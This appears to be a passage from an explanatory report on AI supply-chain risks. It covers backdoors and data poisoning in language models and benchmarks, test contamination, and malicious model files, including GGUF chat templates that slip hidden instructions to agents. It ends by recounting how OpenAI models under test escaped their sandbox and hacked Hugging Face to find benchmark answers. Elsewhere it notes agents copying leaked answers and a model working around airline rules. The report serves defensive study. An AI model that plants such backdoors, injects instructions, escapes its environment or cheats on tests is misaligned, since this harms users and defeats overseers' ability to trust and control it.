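At the lowest rate in the table, the amount of poison is close to Souly's. The backdoor still exists, since the agent never issued the command on the same tasks without the trigger, but it worked in only 0.07% of single tries. With 250 documents, each only about 200 tokens long in this experiment, Hu and colleagues found no effect at any model size.

Although 250 documents can make a model produce gibberish, that doesn't mean 250 can make an agent give an attacker control of a computer. Getting 500,000 documents into a dataset would be much harder. At the success rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for comments, an attacker would have to try nearly 400 million pages. We don't know how little poison the natural trigger needs, because Hu and colleagues tested it only with 2,500 documents or fewer and with the full amount.

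The effect of model size is the other open question. In Hu's main experiment, the attack's success rate rose with every increase in size, and the researchers suspect that larger models are better at retaining rare associations through post-training. But the planted opinions in the comment-section study faded more in larger models after clean instruction tuning. Both findings may hold because opinions about well-known companies affect ordinary answers, which post-training reshapes, while a backdoor has no visible effect until its trigger appears. Neither experiment went beyond 4 billion weights, and the leading commercial models are orders of magnitude larger. Hu and colleagues expect those models to be at least as vulnerable, but they are extrapolating from three sizes.

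### Filtering

The most obvious remedy is to filter out poisoned examples before training. How good the filter needs to be depends on how much the attacker can plant. If an attacker plants 250 documents, a filter that catches 60% of them leaves 100, which wasn't enough in Souly's experiment. If the attacker plants 25,000, a filter that catches 99% still leaves 250. Filtering therefore makes an attack harder but not impossible, and it helps most when the attacker's access is limited.

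Filters work well on poisoned data that looks odd. Draganov and colleagues tested two filters on a conventional backdoor triggered by a nonsense word, and both caught every poisoned example. One looked for unusually frequent words, and the other used a language model to judge each example.

Hu's documents would be harder to catch because they read like normal technical writing. But they all contain the same web address, so a developer might find them by looking for commands that recur across thousands of unrelated pages. The researchers added the documents to FineWeb after its makers had filtered it, so nobody knows how many a filter would have removed.

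Other poisoned data contains little or nothing suspicious. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, the poisoned examples paired a harmful question and a trigger word with only the answer "Sure". A filter that checks answers for harmful content would find none. After fine-tuning, when the trigger followed a new harmful question, Llama models often said "Sure" and then answered it, with success rates of up to about 80%. GPT-3.5 Turbo usually stopped after "Sure".

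The hardest cases involve text that another AI model wrote. Researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program trained a "student" model on sequences of numbers from a "teacher" model that preferred owls, and the student came to prefer owls too. The preference carried over only if both models had started from the same base model, which seemed to limit the danger.

Draganov and colleagues removed that limit. They told a model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and had it write short answers to everyday requests. Then they deleted every answer with a detectable reference to the target. The remaining answers looked harmless. For example, one answered a question about what an API is with "A software intermediary". Models from other companies still came to favour the target after training on these answers.

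The researchers then gave the defender unrealistic advantages by telling a language model exactly how the attack worked and what its target was. They asked it to pick out the poisoned examples, but it flagged fewer than 6% of them. After this filtering, GPT-4.1 still named Ronald Reagan as its favourite in 64% of answers, compared with 80% when the researchers had only removed a random tenth of the data. Having another model reword every answer reduced the figure to 60%. Rewording helped more with the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, where the figure fell from 78% to 24%.

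The data still changed the models' behaviour after screening. However, every example in these fine-tuning datasets came from the poisoned source, so the results are most relevant to developers who download or buy a complete dataset.

### Adding clean data

The evidence above suggests that adding clean data usually doesn't weaken a backdoor, although it lowers the share of poisoned data. It can even help the attacker by keeping the backdoor hidden. In the *SilentCall* runs, a model that saw more poisoned examples than clean ones tended to misbehave without the trigger as well, which would reveal the backdoor.

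Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that poisoned data that has no effect by itself can start to work when a developer adds clean data. They told Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, to answer only in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on them alone never answered in German.

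The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users. After this training, the fine-tuned model answered in German for 72% of test questions that mentioned Michael and for none that didn't. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps did not have this effect. With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the attack worked best when 30% were poisoned and failed when all of them were.

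Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple statistical model. In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name Michael always appear together, so training can't tell which of them goes with German. It tends to attribute the German to the task, which makes up most of each example. Clean lists contain the same task without German, which leaves the name as the only explanation. The expected strength of the backdoor is

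L = 1 ÷ (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

where *p* is the number of poisoned examples, *n* the number of clean ones, and *q* how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* stand for the model's initial resistance to linking German with the task and with the name. With the illustrative values *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to about 76%. Unrelated clean examples (*q* = 0) leave it at 3%.

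The experiments fit this pattern. The German answers disappeared when the researchers replaced the clean number lists with general instructions, and when they removed the names that acted as the trigger. The pattern also appears outside number lists. In a small program that recognises handwritten digits, 500 mislabelled pictures with a white patch in the corner had little effect on other kinds of digit. Adding 9,000 clean pictures raised the share of patched digits that the program misread as a 7 from 9.8% to 60.5%.

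In a more worrying test, the poisoned examples showed a model cheating on tasks under an instruction that encouraged cheating. A model trained only on these examples gave harmful answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under that instruction, up from 4.3% before training. When 80% of the training examples were clean, the rate was 15.7%.

Clarke and colleagues tested only small models, mostly with fine-tuning that changes a small set of added weights, and they didn't test pretraining. Still, their result suggests that testing bought data on its own can miss a backdoor. The landlords' software company might fine-tune a trial model on its 2,000 bought examples, see nothing wrong, and then mix them with its 40,000 customer-service messages. If the bought examples have some distinguishing feature, such as a template that only the supplier uses, the messages could provide the contrast needed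 for the backdoor to work. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such features before mixing data from different sources, but they haven't tested this.

### Clean training afterwards

Clean data weakens a backdoor more when it follows the poisoned data than when the two are mixed. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning and followed them with 100,000 clean ones, the backdoor almost disappeared. In pretraining it faded more slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. But developers normally shuffle their data, so poisoned examples appear throughout a training stage, and only the next stage can be free of them.

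Developers who control their post-training data can use it to weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues tested this on models with a backdoor that made them switch to German after a trigger. They targeted the backdoor directly by training the models on German questions with English answers. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 of these examples were enough to cut the attack success rate to below 30%. For Pythia, 2,000 brought it close to zero. The examples didn't contain the trigger, so a developer wouldn't need to know it. But the developer would need to know what the backdoor does, and in practice that is usually unknown too.

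Hu's post-training was more realistic because it wasn't aimed at any particular backdoor, but it didn't remove this one. The first stage alone went through about 144,000 clean examples five times. For the largest model and the natural trigger, the backdoor's success rate averaged only 30.2% before post-training, because the model didn't yet know the format in which an agent receives requests. Clean post-training taught it that format, which made the backdoor usable. The success rate was 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third.

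Hu and colleagues think that post-training taught the agent how to use commands but never contradicted the false claim it learned from the documents. If they are right, training on examples of an agent refusing to run programs from unfamiliar addresses might weaken the backdoor, much as the English answers did for Souly's models, but they didn't test this. They also left out a step that many developers now add between pretraining and post-training, training the model on a smaller, higher-quality collection of text. Nobody yet knows how well a backdoor survives that step.

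## What can go wrong with test data from outside?

A faulty test does harm through the decisions people base on its score, since running a test doesn't normally change a model's weights. Developers use scores to decide whether a model is ready for release and which safeguards it needs, and customers use them to decide what to buy. Anthropic, for example, sets threshold scores in advance. If a model scores below them, the benchmark tasks alone are enough to show that it can't do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model had roughly reached those thresholds, so the benchmarks could no longer rule out that ability. The company therefore relied mainly on its staff's impressions and a survey of 16 employees when it judged that the model did not need the next level of protection.

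A faulty test can also affect the model indirectly, because developers save many versions of a model during training and use benchmark scores to choose one. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), which describes two open models, warns that developers can be led to choose a worse version when the training data contains test questions or answers, a problem called contamination.

### Wrong questions and wrong answers

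SWE-bench Verified was long the standard test of models' programming ability. Each problem gives the model a real bug report from one of 12 open-source projects, along with the project's code from before the bug was fixed. The model writes a fix, and hidden tests check whether it works. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024. To create it, software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an earlier version, with three engineers on each problem, and kept 500.

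Eighteen months later the company stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, contamination and the fact that many of the checks reject correct repairs. OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of 138 problems that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems (about 82). Most often, the checks required a detail that wasn't in the bug report, such as a function with a particular name. Others tested for more than the report described, as when a report described one bug and the checks covered three.

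The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI had picked problems that models often failed. Still, the 82 faulty problems make up 16% of the benchmark's 500. A model that couldn't guess the hidden requirements would therefore score at most about 84%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. Small gains near the top were weak evidence of better programming skill. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

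Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, had a similar problem with its own benchmark. FrontierMath contains hundreds of original mathematics problems that take specialists hours or days. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. The final result in June, given in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, was that 42% had errors. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy Digital Applied, reports that scores rose after the correction but the ranking of models stayed broadly the same.

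Errors can also hide a difference between models. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic describes a test in which the model plays an airline's customer-service agent and must follow the airline's rules. On the original version, Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% and the smaller Sonnet 4.5 scored 70%. After Anthropic corrected several errors in the tasks and grading, Opus 4.5 scored 87.8% and Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.4%.

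Some of these corrections are debatable. Under the answer key, the agent was supposed to refuse changes to the cheapest tickets, but Opus 4.5 found ways around the rule, such as upgrading the passenger first and then changing the flight. This followed the wording of the rules but arguably not their purpose. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since it wrote the corrections and its own model gained from them.

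### Test questions in the training data

A public benchmark can get into training data without anyone intending it. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper from the team behind a group of open models, lists three routes: web pages that quote the questions, synthetic examples based on benchmark problems, and public datasets that include the test questions. The third could easily affect the landlords' software company if the makers of its 40,000 customer-service messages had copied some from the benchmark it later uses. The score in its brochure would then partly measure memorization.

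SWE-bench Verified was especially exposed because its problems and solutions come from public code that many developers train on. OpenAI first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its engineers considered almost impossible. In one, the model's written reasoning included a setting that the bug report hadn't specified and the software version that introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem over 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. Gemini could recite much of a problem's description and repair from its identification number alone.

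Developers try to prevent this by searching their training data for the test questions. The K2-Horizon team split every benchmark question into overlapping runs of eight tokens and looked for the same runs in the training documents. When they found a match, they measured how far it extended, giving more weight to rare wording. They then removed the matching documents for the 18 benchmarks they report. The team acknowledges that this method can't find paraphrased or translated questions. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which paraphrased questions got past such checks and still raised scores.

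The same thing has happened to a commercial developer. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic used three methods:

- It removed documents that contained at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark.
- For longer tests, it removed documents in which more than 40% of the 20-token runs matched the test.
- It removed documents containing a "canary string", a distinctive code that some benchmark makers add to their files so that developers can find and exclude them.

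Rephrased questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, were still in the data afterwards, along with official solutions and answers written by other models. In one example, Opus 4.5 ended its working with the sum 27,903 + 32,768 and gave the result as 237. The sum is 60,671, but 237 is the correct answer to the competition question, so the model had probably memorised that answer.

Newer checks also compare meaning. The Nemotron 3.5 developers used both shared wording and similar meaning to find suspicious pairs of training examples and test questions. They then used a language model to classify each pair as a copy, a paraphrase, a leaked answer or only similar in style. The model labeled about 3% of the pairs as severe contamination. This method should catch many paraphrases, but outsiders usually can't use it because they can't see the training data.

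Outsiders have to look in the model's behaviour for signs that it was trained on the test data. *Excess Separability* describes one method, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to a benchmark's questions in their published order and in shuffled orders. The order carries no useful information, so a model that assigns a higher probability to the published order was almost certainly trained on the file.

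To estimate how much contamination distorts comparisons between models, Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tested models on both the original wording of test questions and paraphrases. They first checked the method on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. After adjusting for differences in difficulty, these models scored 18.7 percentage points higher on the original wording. Models trained only on the legitimate training examples showed no such advantage.

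They then ranked 47 public models on four benchmarks, once using the original questions and once using the paraphrases. The two rankings were almost identical, and no model moved more than three places. By contrast, two of the deliberately contaminated models fell 10 and 17 places on a mathematics benchmark when tested on the paraphrases. If most developers train on similar web text, their models probably memorise similar amounts, which raises all the scores together.

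The result is encouraging for someone choosing between models on the same benchmark, but less so for anyone who uses a fixed pass mark, such as a release threshold or a contract that requires 80% accuracy, because a shared increase in scores still lifts models over the mark. The 47 models are also from 2024 or earlier. The paraphrase comparison misses models trained on paraphrased questions, although Xiao and Cheng got a similar ranking with newly written questions, which do expose such models.

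### Answers that a model can look up

Many models can now search the web, so they can find the answers to a public test even if none were in their training data. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) tested three search agents from the company Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions. For about 3.4% of the questions, the agents found a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face, with answers. The official copy requires permission to open, but other users had uploaded copies that anyone could open. In one case an agent worked out an answer, found a different one in an uploaded copy, and gave that instead.

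When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. The total score changed much less, since leaks on 3.4% of questions can change it by at most 3.4 points. But leading models' scores often differ by less than that. The researchers point out that OpenAI's o3 beat its o4-mini by only 2.2 points.

Older tests leak more. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied six medical benchmarks, most of which draw on exam questions that study websites and forums have copied for years. On one benchmark, an agent from Alibaba retrieved the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. Overall, leaks raised scores by up to 4%. The agent sometimes searched for the benchmark a question came from instead of the medical question itself. That alone didn't help consistently, but finding the answer did. In 39 cases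 on the MedQA benchmark where the agent found a leaked answer, its own answers were right 8% of the time just before and 90% just after.

A leak doesn't always change the score much. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, yet it scored 99% with web search and 97% without. It could probably have answered most of the questions without those pages.

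BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions from OpenAI, is harder to protect because it measures how well an agent finds obscure facts online. Anthropic first reported a score of 86.81% for a team of Claude Opus 4.6 agents. In March 2026, after improving its checks, it found 11 questions that the agents had answered in a way the test didn't intend. When Anthropic blocked the leaking pages and reran those questions, the agents still got eight right, so the score fell only to 86.57%. For a single agent, the new checks found three more cases, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. These changes reflect only the cases that the earlier checks missed, so they don't show how often leaks occur in total.

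Blocking known pages works only until someone posts another copy. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic also had a model read every transcript for signs of a leak, and staff confirmed the flagged cases by hand. Taking the test off the live web is more thorough. BrowseComp-Plus, a variant of BrowseComp, gives every agent the same fixed collection of about 100,000 documents that people have checked. This makes results repeatable, but the test no longer measures whether an agent can handle the live web.

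### Benchmarks built to do harm

The faults described so far were accidents or shortcuts, but an attacker could also exploit developers' wish for higher scores. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, built data that both raises a model's benchmark score and plants a backdoor in the model.

A normal backdoor attack is designed only to leave a model's ordinary performance unharmed, which helps it escape notice but gives nobody a reason to use the data. Developers usually judge a new training dataset by training on it and seeing whether the score goes up. An attacker whose data raises the score can therefore get developers to keep the dataset, and the backdoor with it.

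The researchers tested three tasks. In the first, answering general-knowledge questions from the benchmark MMLU, the trigger was a change in the answer labels from "A." to "(A)", which made the backdoored model always choose the first option. In the second, judging the mood of tweets, the model labelled any tweet about AI as negative. In the third, it refused harmless requests about two sensitive subjects, such as a request for advice on preventing self-harm.

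Wu and colleagues tested five scenarios on each of three tasks, varying what the attacker controls and how the developer uses it. They ran every scenario on two models, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion weights and Gemma 3 with 4 billion, for a total of 30 configurations. They poisoned 2%, 5% or 10% of the examples, depending on the task. The table gives the range of results across the tasks and models.

| What the attacker controls | What the developer trains on | Rise in benchmark score (points) | Attack success rate |
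|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The attacker's training data | 2.3 to 37.3 | 91.7% to 100% |
| Test data | The test questions themselves | 19.4 to 53.2 | 87.3% to 100% |
| Test data | New examples that an AI model wrote from the test questions | 19.2 to 42.8 | 94.3% to 100% |
| Test data | The same, after removing examples that closely resemble the test | 17.5 to 42.1 | 90.3% to 100% |
| Training and test data | The attacker's training data | 14.8 to 46.8 | 82.3% to 100% |

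The score rose and the backdoor worked in all 30 configurations. The attacks in the three middle rows work only if the developer trains on test questions or on anything derived from them. The attacks in the other two rows are more troubling because they work even when the developer keeps training and test data apart, as good practice requires.

In the first row, the benchmark is clean and the improvement is real, because most of the attacker's examples are useful. In the last row, the improvement is false. For the general-knowledge task, the attacker used one of four equivalent wordings for the instruction before each question, depending on the position of the correct answer. Qwen learned this code in training, which raised its score from 62.8% to 99.2% without adding any knowledge.

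The poison was hard to remove. Having an AI model rewrite the test questions almost always removed odd triggers such as rare tokens and invisible characters, but two other triggers, parentheses around the option labels and AI as the topic of the question, survived in more than 99% of cases. Two common filters, one that looks for unusual text and one that looks for examples a model has trouble learning, found at most 2.8% of the poisoned examples. The poisoned text was more predictable than the clean text, so a filter that looks for unusually predictable examples might do better.

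These are small models, and the researchers ran each configuration only once. They didn't test whether real developers would adopt the data, which also depends on the supplier's reputation. The percentages amount to between 266 and 1,000 poisoned examples, and far fewer have been enough in other fine-tuning experiments. The type of training also affects how well poisoning works. When Wu and colleagues poisoned preference data, the attack succeeded at most 30% of the time.

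Wu and colleagues leave out cases in which the developer uses the attacker's data only for testing, because testing compares the model's answers with a key and doesn't change its weights. Testing can still affect later behavior in one case, when an agent rewrites its own instructions and tools after each round of tests. Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, showed that a poisoned benchmark can lead such an agent to write insecure code on later tasks of the same kind, even when those tasks don't call for it. The attack changed the agent's instructions or tools, not its weights, and it didn't work on every system. Programs included in a benchmark can also attack the computer that runs them.

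### Public or private tests?

Developers can avoid many leaks by keeping the questions secret, which makes a test harder to memorise, look up or train on. A private test also costs more, because someone has to write and check new questions. For GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, specialists write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results. OpenAI calls this approach resource-intensive but increasingly necessary. Even private questions are never completely secret, because anyone who tests a commercial model normally sends them to its developer's servers.

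The main disadvantage of secrecy is that outsiders can't check the questions, the answers or who has seen them. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a record score on FrontierMath, a benchmark most people thought was hidden from AI companies. Epoch AI disclosed only afterwards that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI now states on the benchmark's page that OpenAI has exclusive access to part of it.

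The score was also hard to interpret. OpenAI's announcement for o3 gave two results, at least 25% and at most 10%. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*, Epoch's test of the released model in April 2025 came out closer to 10%, but both the model and the set of problems had changed in the meantime. In a comment on the forum post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a member of Epoch's team wrote that they didn't know what the higher scores meant and suggested that extra computing power or tools might explain them. None of this is evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems, but neither the public nor rival companies could check for themselves and rule it out.

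Publishing a test doesn't guarantee that someone will check it thoroughly. SWE-bench Verified was public from the start, and OpenAI published its audit 18 months later. FrontierMath's corrections also came about 18 months after OpenAI's announcement. In both cases, an organisation with a stake in the benchmark found the faults through a large review.

Evaluators now combine the two approaches. Epoch has published 12 FrontierMath problems with records of how models answered them, so that anyone can inspect the method, but it scores models on the private problems. The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes reasoning puzzles, publishes some for developers to train on and tests models on a private set. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.6 on the public puzzles from the first version of the test, and the model scored 94% when the foundation tested it on private ones. A high score shows that the model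 can solve new puzzles of that type, though practice on similar ones may have helped. The model scored 69.2% on the second version, for which it had no specific training.

Another solution is to ask questions that nobody has answered. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) collects 68 mathematical problems that were unsolved as of August 2026. Models must write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, so the questions can be public and there is no answer key to leak. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra, one of the first five models tested, solved two of the 68 problems (3%).

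Someone could still solve a problem and publish the proof, which later models might learn. By late October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68. Epoch AI therefore lists every solution and reports that the training data of all models tested so far ended before the first solution appeared. A mistake in translating a problem into Lean could also make it easier than intended. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* explains that 50 of the translations came from an existing Google project and AI wrote the other 18, which passed a first review but may contain errors.

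The landlords' software company can't use this method, since no program can prove that a reply to a tenant is good. It could set aside a few hundred real repair requests, have its staff mark which are urgent, and keep them out of training. This test would take a few days to make and would measure the company's actual task better than a public customer-service benchmark. It must not include the requests the company sent to its supplier, because the supplier wrote its 2,000 training examples to imitate those, so the model would in effect have seen the test.

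## Can opening a downloaded model or dataset run an attacker's code?

Some file formats allow a downloaded model or dataset to run an attacker's code when someone opens it. A malicious file can therefore do harm immediately, whereas poisoned training data and faulty tests do harm slowly, through what a model learns or how good it appears to be. The attacker's code usually has the same access to the computer as the person who opened the file, so it can steal saved passwords or install other software. The model may still work normally, so the victim has little reason to suspect anything.

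### Files that contain instructions

A model's weights are numbers, which can't run code by themselves. They are useless without the model's structure, which determines how the model combines them, so developers like to save both together. Python, the programming language most of them use, has a built-in tool for this called pickle. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved object. Some of these instructions make Python call a function, and an attacker can choose a function that starts another program. Python follows the instructions while it loads the file, so the attacker's program can start before anyone uses the model.

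*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compares how five widely used toolkits save and load models. All five offer at least one method that can run arbitrary code by design. Most of the safer methods are more limited. PyTorch, which many language-model developers use, has a restricted setting that accepts only tables of numbers and simple values, so the user has to get the model's structure from somewhere else. ONNX, a format meant to work across toolkits, allows only a fixed list of mathematical operations and can't represent many models built with the toolkit scikit-learn.

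Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, holds only numbers, and its loader rejects any file with extra data after them. GGUF, the usual format for running a language model on one's own computer, packs the weights and settings into one file and doesn't run code when it loads. But the programs that read it ignore anything after the last weights, so an attacker can hide data there.

| What someone opens | Can it run an attacker's code? |
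|---|---|
| Pickle file, no restrictions | Yes, by design |
| Pickle file, PyTorch's restricted setting | No, unless the loader has a flaw |
| SavedModel file (from the toolkit TensorFlow) | Yes, by design |
| Keras file (from another toolkit), "safe mode" on | No, unless safe mode has a flaw, and researchers have found some |
| Safetensors or GGUF file | No, unless the program that reads it has a flaw |
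| Repository with its own loading code | Yes, if the user or the software lets that code run |

The last row exists because some models have a structure that the standard toolkits don't support, so their developers publish Python code alongside the weights. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, runs this code only if the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` option. Some datasets also need code, for example to unpack an unusual type of file. When Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) wrote *Models Are Codes*, Hugging Face's dataset library ran a dataset's loading script by default.

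Chat templates are a less obvious risk. A chat template is a short program, supplied with the model, that combines the user's messages, earlier answers and any standing instructions into the single text the model reads. Software for running GGUF files usually prevents the template from reaching the rest of the computer. But a malicious template can still add text to the conversation that the user never sees, including orders to the model in the user's name. Models in the safetensors format have templates too, in a separate file next to the weights.

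Hu and colleagues used about 500,000 poisoned documents to make an agent run an attacker's program. An attacker can attempt the same thing with a few lines in a template, without changing the model's weights.

### How common are malicious files?

Zhao and colleagues ran a detector for three months on a copy of Hugging Face maintained by Ant Group, a Chinese financial company. Among more than 705,000 models and 176,000 datasets, they found 91 malicious models and nine malicious dataset scripts, or about one model in 7,700 and one dataset in 20,000. Some gave an attacker remote control of the computer, and others stole passwords from the browser.

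GGUF was rated as secure because it had no known way to carry code. In July 2025, Pillar Security showed that an attacker could hide instructions in a GGUF file's template. Hodgkinson, in *Trust at Inference Time*, then examined the templates of about 156,000 GGUF models that were on Hugging Face in January 2026. He found nothing malicious and called the danger a "plausible but currently unexploited risk".

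By November someone was exploiting it. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the hub, which found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. All five were GGUF files. According to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026), 226,310 of the repositories held GGUF files, so about one in 45,000 of those was malicious.

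Two accounts uploaded the five models and advertised most of them as "uncensored", meaning less likely to refuse requests. In three of them, a common phrase in the user's message made the template add a fake instruction to download and run a script, aimed at agents that can run commands. The other two had a remote-control program for Windows hidden after the weights. The attacker published them with normal templates on 22 and 24 November, then replaced the templates on 26 November. From then on, the models began each answer with a command that would unpack and start the hidden program if the user copied and ran it. As ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) points out, loading any of the five files did nothing by itself, because a person or an agent had to run a command.

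Düzgün's reassuring figure of five in three million covers only harmful templates and programs hidden in GGUF files. It excludes malicious pickle files and scripts that fetch their harmful part later. The scan also took place on a single day. If it had taken place on 25 November, the templates in the two remote-control models would have looked normal, although the hidden program was already there.

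It also doesn't cover subtler templates. Hodgkinson gives a deliberately crude example, a template that makes a coding model put the same default password into every login system it writes. An instruction like that doesn't download anything, and an attacker could word it as ordinary advice.

The number of downloads doesn't show how many people the attack harmed, either. Hugging Face counts downloads, not users, and people who downloaded the two remote-control models before 26 November got the hidden program but not the template that would have led them to start it. *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* (黃, 2026) reports that the total had reached 2,807 by the time the hub took the models down on 29 November. On the same day, KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a copy of one model, with a hash matching the malicious file, was still available on Ollama, another site for downloading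 models, where it had 173 downloads. A hub can't remove copies on other sites or on users' computers.

### Imitated releases and abandoned names

An attacker can get people to run a malicious script by making it seem to come from someone they trust, without needing a clever file. In May 2026 someone copied OpenAI's Privacy Filter into a repository under the name "Open-OSS". The description was almost identical to OpenAI's, except that it told users to run a script from the repository. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026), the script pretended to load a model, then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site that led to the installation of a password-stealing program on Windows. The function that fetched the command had a name suggesting that it checked the file for tampering.

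The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models in under 18 hours, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer, a security company, thinks the attacker almost certainly inflated these numbers. All but ten of the accounts that liked the repository had names that fit one of two automatically generated patterns. Some of them also followed an account that had six more repositories with a nearly identical script. Hugging Face removed the imitation after HiddenLayer reported it. The case shows that a high download count is poor evidence that a model is safe.

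A careful user would have noticed that "Open-OSS" isn't OpenAI, but it is harder to notice when an attacker takes over a name that used to be genuine. Zhao and colleagues describe attackers who register model or dataset names that a respected organisation has abandoned, a tactic known as AI Jacking. Programs and tutorials that refer to the old name may then lead people to the attacker's files. Buyers of expired web domains exploit the same weakness in image datasets. An attacker can also steal the access key to an active account and publish under its name. Developers can protect themselves against both attacks by requesting an exact version of a model, identified by its hash.

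### What does "flagged" mean?

The Next Web (2026) reports that Protect AI, a security company that scans models for Hugging Face, had found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious issues" across 51,700 models. Protect AI also keeps a public database of the models it has flagged. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched GitHub, the main site for sharing program code, for projects that mention the 16,977 models listed in the database in January 2026. They found 3,757 of the models (22.1%) in 5,040 repositories.

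But a flag usually means that a file could run code or contains something an attacker might use, not that someone intended harm. The flagged model that appears most often in public code is a tiny one that Hugging Face made to test its own software. YOLO11, a popular program for recognising objects in pictures, is also flagged. In 2024, the security company JFrog found about 100 models that took hidden actions when someone loaded them. Most looked like harmless demonstrations by researchers or curious users, according to *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* (l33tdawg, 2024).

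The study by Nguyen and colleagues is therefore better evidence about how developers load models than about how many attacks there are. The researchers used a program that finds common structures in code to analyse 1,156 Python files from 817 projects. None of the usage patterns it found included a check on where the model came from or whether the file had changed. The program would miss a check that few projects make, and the researchers acknowledge that some checks may happen outside the code they examined.

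They then found 554 places where the code loaded a flagged model in a way that made its particular flaw relevant, and 553 of these lacked the protection. Most of the cases involved formats such as pickle. In 272 of those, the developer had used a function that offers no protection, and in 261 the developer had turned the protection off or not asked for it. The figure of 261 may overstate the danger, because PyTorch made its restricted setting the default in version 2.6, released in January 2025. Code that doesn't mention the setting is therefore safe from ordinary pickle attacks only in that version or later. Another 48 places explicitly allowed the repository's own code to run.

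Turning off the protection to load a harmless pickle file is still risky, because it also stays off for the next version of that file, which may come from someone who has stolen the publisher's account. The pickle format also spreads to other models through fine-tuning. Nguyen and colleagues followed one flagged model, which classifies text as positive or negative and has more than 655,000 downloads. Other people had fine-tuned it into 24 new models, and only four of these had moved to safetensors.

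### The July 2026 breach

Hugging Face processes the datasets that people upload, and between 9 and 13 July 2026 an attacker used this to break into the company. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in the processing system and ran code on one of its machines. According to a later company timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), one weakness exposed files on the machine, including access keys, and the other let the attacker run code. The attacker then collected more credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend.

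Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. It said that an AI agent had carried out the whole attack, but it didn't know whose agent it was. It had found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and it had checked that its published software was clean.

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. It had been testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on a public benchmark called ExploitGym, with some of their safeguards turned down. The models broke out of the isolated test environment, then broke into Hugging Face to look for the benchmark's answers.

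According to Hugging Face's timeline, the only customer content the models accessed was five datasets whose names suggest a link to ExploitGym or a similar test, which fits the explanation that the models were trying to cheat. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, calls that explanation a reasonable interpretation of their actions.

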